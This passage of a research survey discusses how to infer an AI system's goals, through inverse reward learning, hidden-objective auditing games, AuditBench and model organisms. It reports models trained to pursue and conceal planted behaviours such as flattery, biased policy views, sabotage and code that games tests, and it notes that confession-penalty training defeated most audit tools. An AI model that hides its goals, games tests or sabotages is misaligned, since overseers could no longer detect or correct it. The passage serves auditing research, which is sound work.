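An earlier experiment shows that several rewards can fit similarly well. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards from two detoxified models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. But during training on the smaller model, the method produced eight reward functions that performed similarly well but emphasised different things. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text.

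The model's training reward came from a single classifier, so the differences between the recovered rewards reflect gaps in the evidence, not disagreements between people. Joselowitz and colleagues, by contrast, see this variety as a strength, since each reward might reflect a different human preference. Their method used non-toxic outputs from the trained model as good examples and toxic outputs from the earlier model as bad ones. This selection already assumes that the goal concerns toxicity, which an auditor might not know.

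The retraining results are encouraging for the smaller model. The original training reduced its probability of producing toxic text from 12.4 to 6.7 per cent, and training on the inferred reward reduced it to 6.2 per cent. The larger model's probability was 23.7 per cent before training, 22.2 per cent after the original training and 22.3 per cent after training on the inferred reward. Because the original training barely changed the larger model, matching its result is weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct.

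Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on *failures*, which are pairs of texts that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost ties. Their method adds a correction to the reward for these pairs and requires a larger reward gap between the two texts. One version finds failures from its own near-ties, and another also uses true toxicity labels. The table compares both versions with a standard method on Pythia-410M. The distance is zero if the inferred reward matches the true one after adjusting for scale and zero point, and it can't exceed 2.

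| Method | Classification score (AUC) | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy method | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from near-ties | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was the furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues' own measurements contradict their description of the near-tie version as the most faithful. The version that came closer to the true reward used labels, which are information from outside the model's choices.

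The paper also proves that the method shrinks the set of acceptable rewards, but the proof works by making the requirements stricter for the same pairs of texts. If the true reward separates two texts only slightly, requiring a larger gap can exclude it unless the whole reward is scaled up. The smaller set can therefore be further from the true reward.

Retraining with the failure-aware reward reduced the rate of toxic outputs to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a standard inferred reward and 4 per cent for the true one. That is a practical improvement, but copying a behaviour is easier than finding the goal behind it. Beigi and colleagues inferred rewards from versions of Llama-2-7B trained on five known reward models, and the rank correlation with the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When they retrained the baseline on the inferred rewards, a judge preferred its answers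 to those of the original trained model 48 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Direct preference optimization, which fits no separate reward function, reached 49.6 per cent using the same two models' outputs.

A separate reward function is useful because researchers can examine its parts. Beigi and colleagues split theirs into features and found 22 that contributed unusually strongly to needlessly long answers, including features for repetition and unnecessary caveats. But they needed examples of the bad behaviour, typically 100 to 500, to find such features, so the method is less suited to problems nobody has noticed.

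Retraining also tests a reward mainly in situations like those it was inferred from. On the original CoinRun levels, a reward for moving right would train just as successful an agent as a reward for reaching the coin. Shaped rewards have the same weakness. A harder test would use the inferred reward to predict choices of a new kind, as Smolin and Wilder did with beliefs.

All of these studies also treat the training reward as the right answer. In CoinRun, a method that perfectly recovered the training reward would have missed what most of the agents were pursuing.

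### Hidden-objective audits

To test whether they can find a goal they haven't been told, researchers need systems whose goals someone else knows. Safety researchers usually call these reference systems *model organisms*.

The best-known test is an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Three found the objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth didn't have the data and failed. Because only one team lacked the data, we can't tell how much that contributed to its failure.

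Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat it many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, in which they planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment or a method that also penalised confessions.

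An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, which had the model continue many pieces of plain text outside the usual conversation format, it succeeded in 58 per cent. Success depended strongly on the training method. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51 per cent of runs on the easiest group, models trained on documents and on examples of concealment. It succeeded in 22 per cent on models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, and for these no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

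One planted behaviour shows why the choice of situations matters. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through ordinary conversation, but when it made the model write the user's side, the model often produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

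In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a human auditor working with an automated agent. The pair correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. Those three models weren't trained to conceal their goal, so the result doesn't show that the same audit would catch a model that hides its goal.

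These audits mostly measure whether an auditor can describe a model's behaviour. AuditBench describes one model's planted behaviour by saying that the model "secretly wants" users to become attached to it. But training could make the model encourage attachment in conversations without giving it that goal, and an auditor who described the conversations correctly would still succeed.

### What training data and activations add

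Knowing how a system was trained can help even when its choices fit several goals. In CoinRun, the training levels alone would have suggested moving the coin as a test, but they wouldn't have shown which goal the agent had learned.

In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) compare a model's answers at successive points in training. A second language model proposes a description of what is changing, such as "answers are becoming more concise". The method keeps the description that best explains the reward scores, then looks for another to explain what remains. The resulting lists captured more than 90 per cent of the reward's behaviour. In a safety example, the method found that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts. The method needs the reward scores as well as the answers, so it explains what training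 encouraged, but the model could still have learned a different goal that earned the same reward.

Internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text, might distinguish goals that lead to the same choices. So far, they have mainly been used to suggest what to investigate. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models was sceptical of AI regulation. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigating agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. It found it in 8 of 16 when it could also use a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features. The features pointed to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about specific policies. But two tools that used only the model's text reached 15 of 16.

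Activation tools can also fail even when they find something relevant. For a model that wrote code to pass particular tests without solving the problem, the tool showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked only general coding questions and missed the behaviour. On the models that had been penalised for confessing and had learned to avoid it, activation tools reduced the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

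To read a goal from activations, a researcher also has to know which activations accompany which goals. This knowledge usually comes from reference systems, so it is useful only if the unknown system represents its goal similarly.

### Whether reference profiles transfer

A reference system has a goal because someone planted it. An ordinary system that acquires a similar goal in another way may make different choices. A researcher who relied on the reference profiles would then misjudge the class shares, as would also happen if a class behaved differently in tests and in real use.

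Training a model to have a hidden goal can also change it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published reference systems trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. On average, the systems kept 86 per cent of the original model's score for conversation but only 47 per cent of its score for natural-looking reasoning. A profile from a damaged system reflects the damage as well as the goal. For example, a reference assistant might leave a fault unrepaired because its training made it worse at programming.

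Wang and colleagues recommend training on preferred and rejected answers instead of only on examples to imitate. They also recommend averaging the trained model's weights with the original's, which keeps the planted behaviour while preserving more of the original abilities. To test a planted behaviour, they check that it disappears without its trigger. For example, they trained models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, then compared the models' answers on cases that were identical except for whether the patient was described as a woman.

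Even when two reference systems behave alike, the activations of one may be harder to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, in models with about 1 billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared at similar rates. Investigators then questioned an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and identified the habit 41 per cent of the time on average. They succeeded only 16 per cent of the time with new models that had learned the habits from the first models' outputs, although the habits were about equally common.

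The most realistic method mixed the habit into the model's original training, and the resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. This suggests that reference systems make interpretability tools look better than they are. But when Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models with a tool that translates activations into words, the tool worked better on models that had kept more of their original abilities. A damaged reference system could therefore make a tool look worse than it is. The best results of Szablewski and colleagues also required comparing each model with a version from before it learned the habit, which an auditor of a deployed system may not have.

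Because Szablewski and colleagues deliberately matched the rates of behaviour, their results don't show whether profiles of choices transfer. A researcher could test this by learning a profile from systems trained in one way and using it to identify systems trained in another. A profile that fails this test is unlikely to work on a system whose goal arose by accident, but one that passes might not work either, because every system in the test would still have a planted goal.

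Accidental changes are harder to study because nobody knows in advance what they will be. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that training on apparently harmless data can make a model less aligned, and that researchers can identify the change only by comparing its behaviour before and after. Models already known to have changed this way would be valuable in a set of reference systems, but developers would know only their behaviour and still have to infer their goals.
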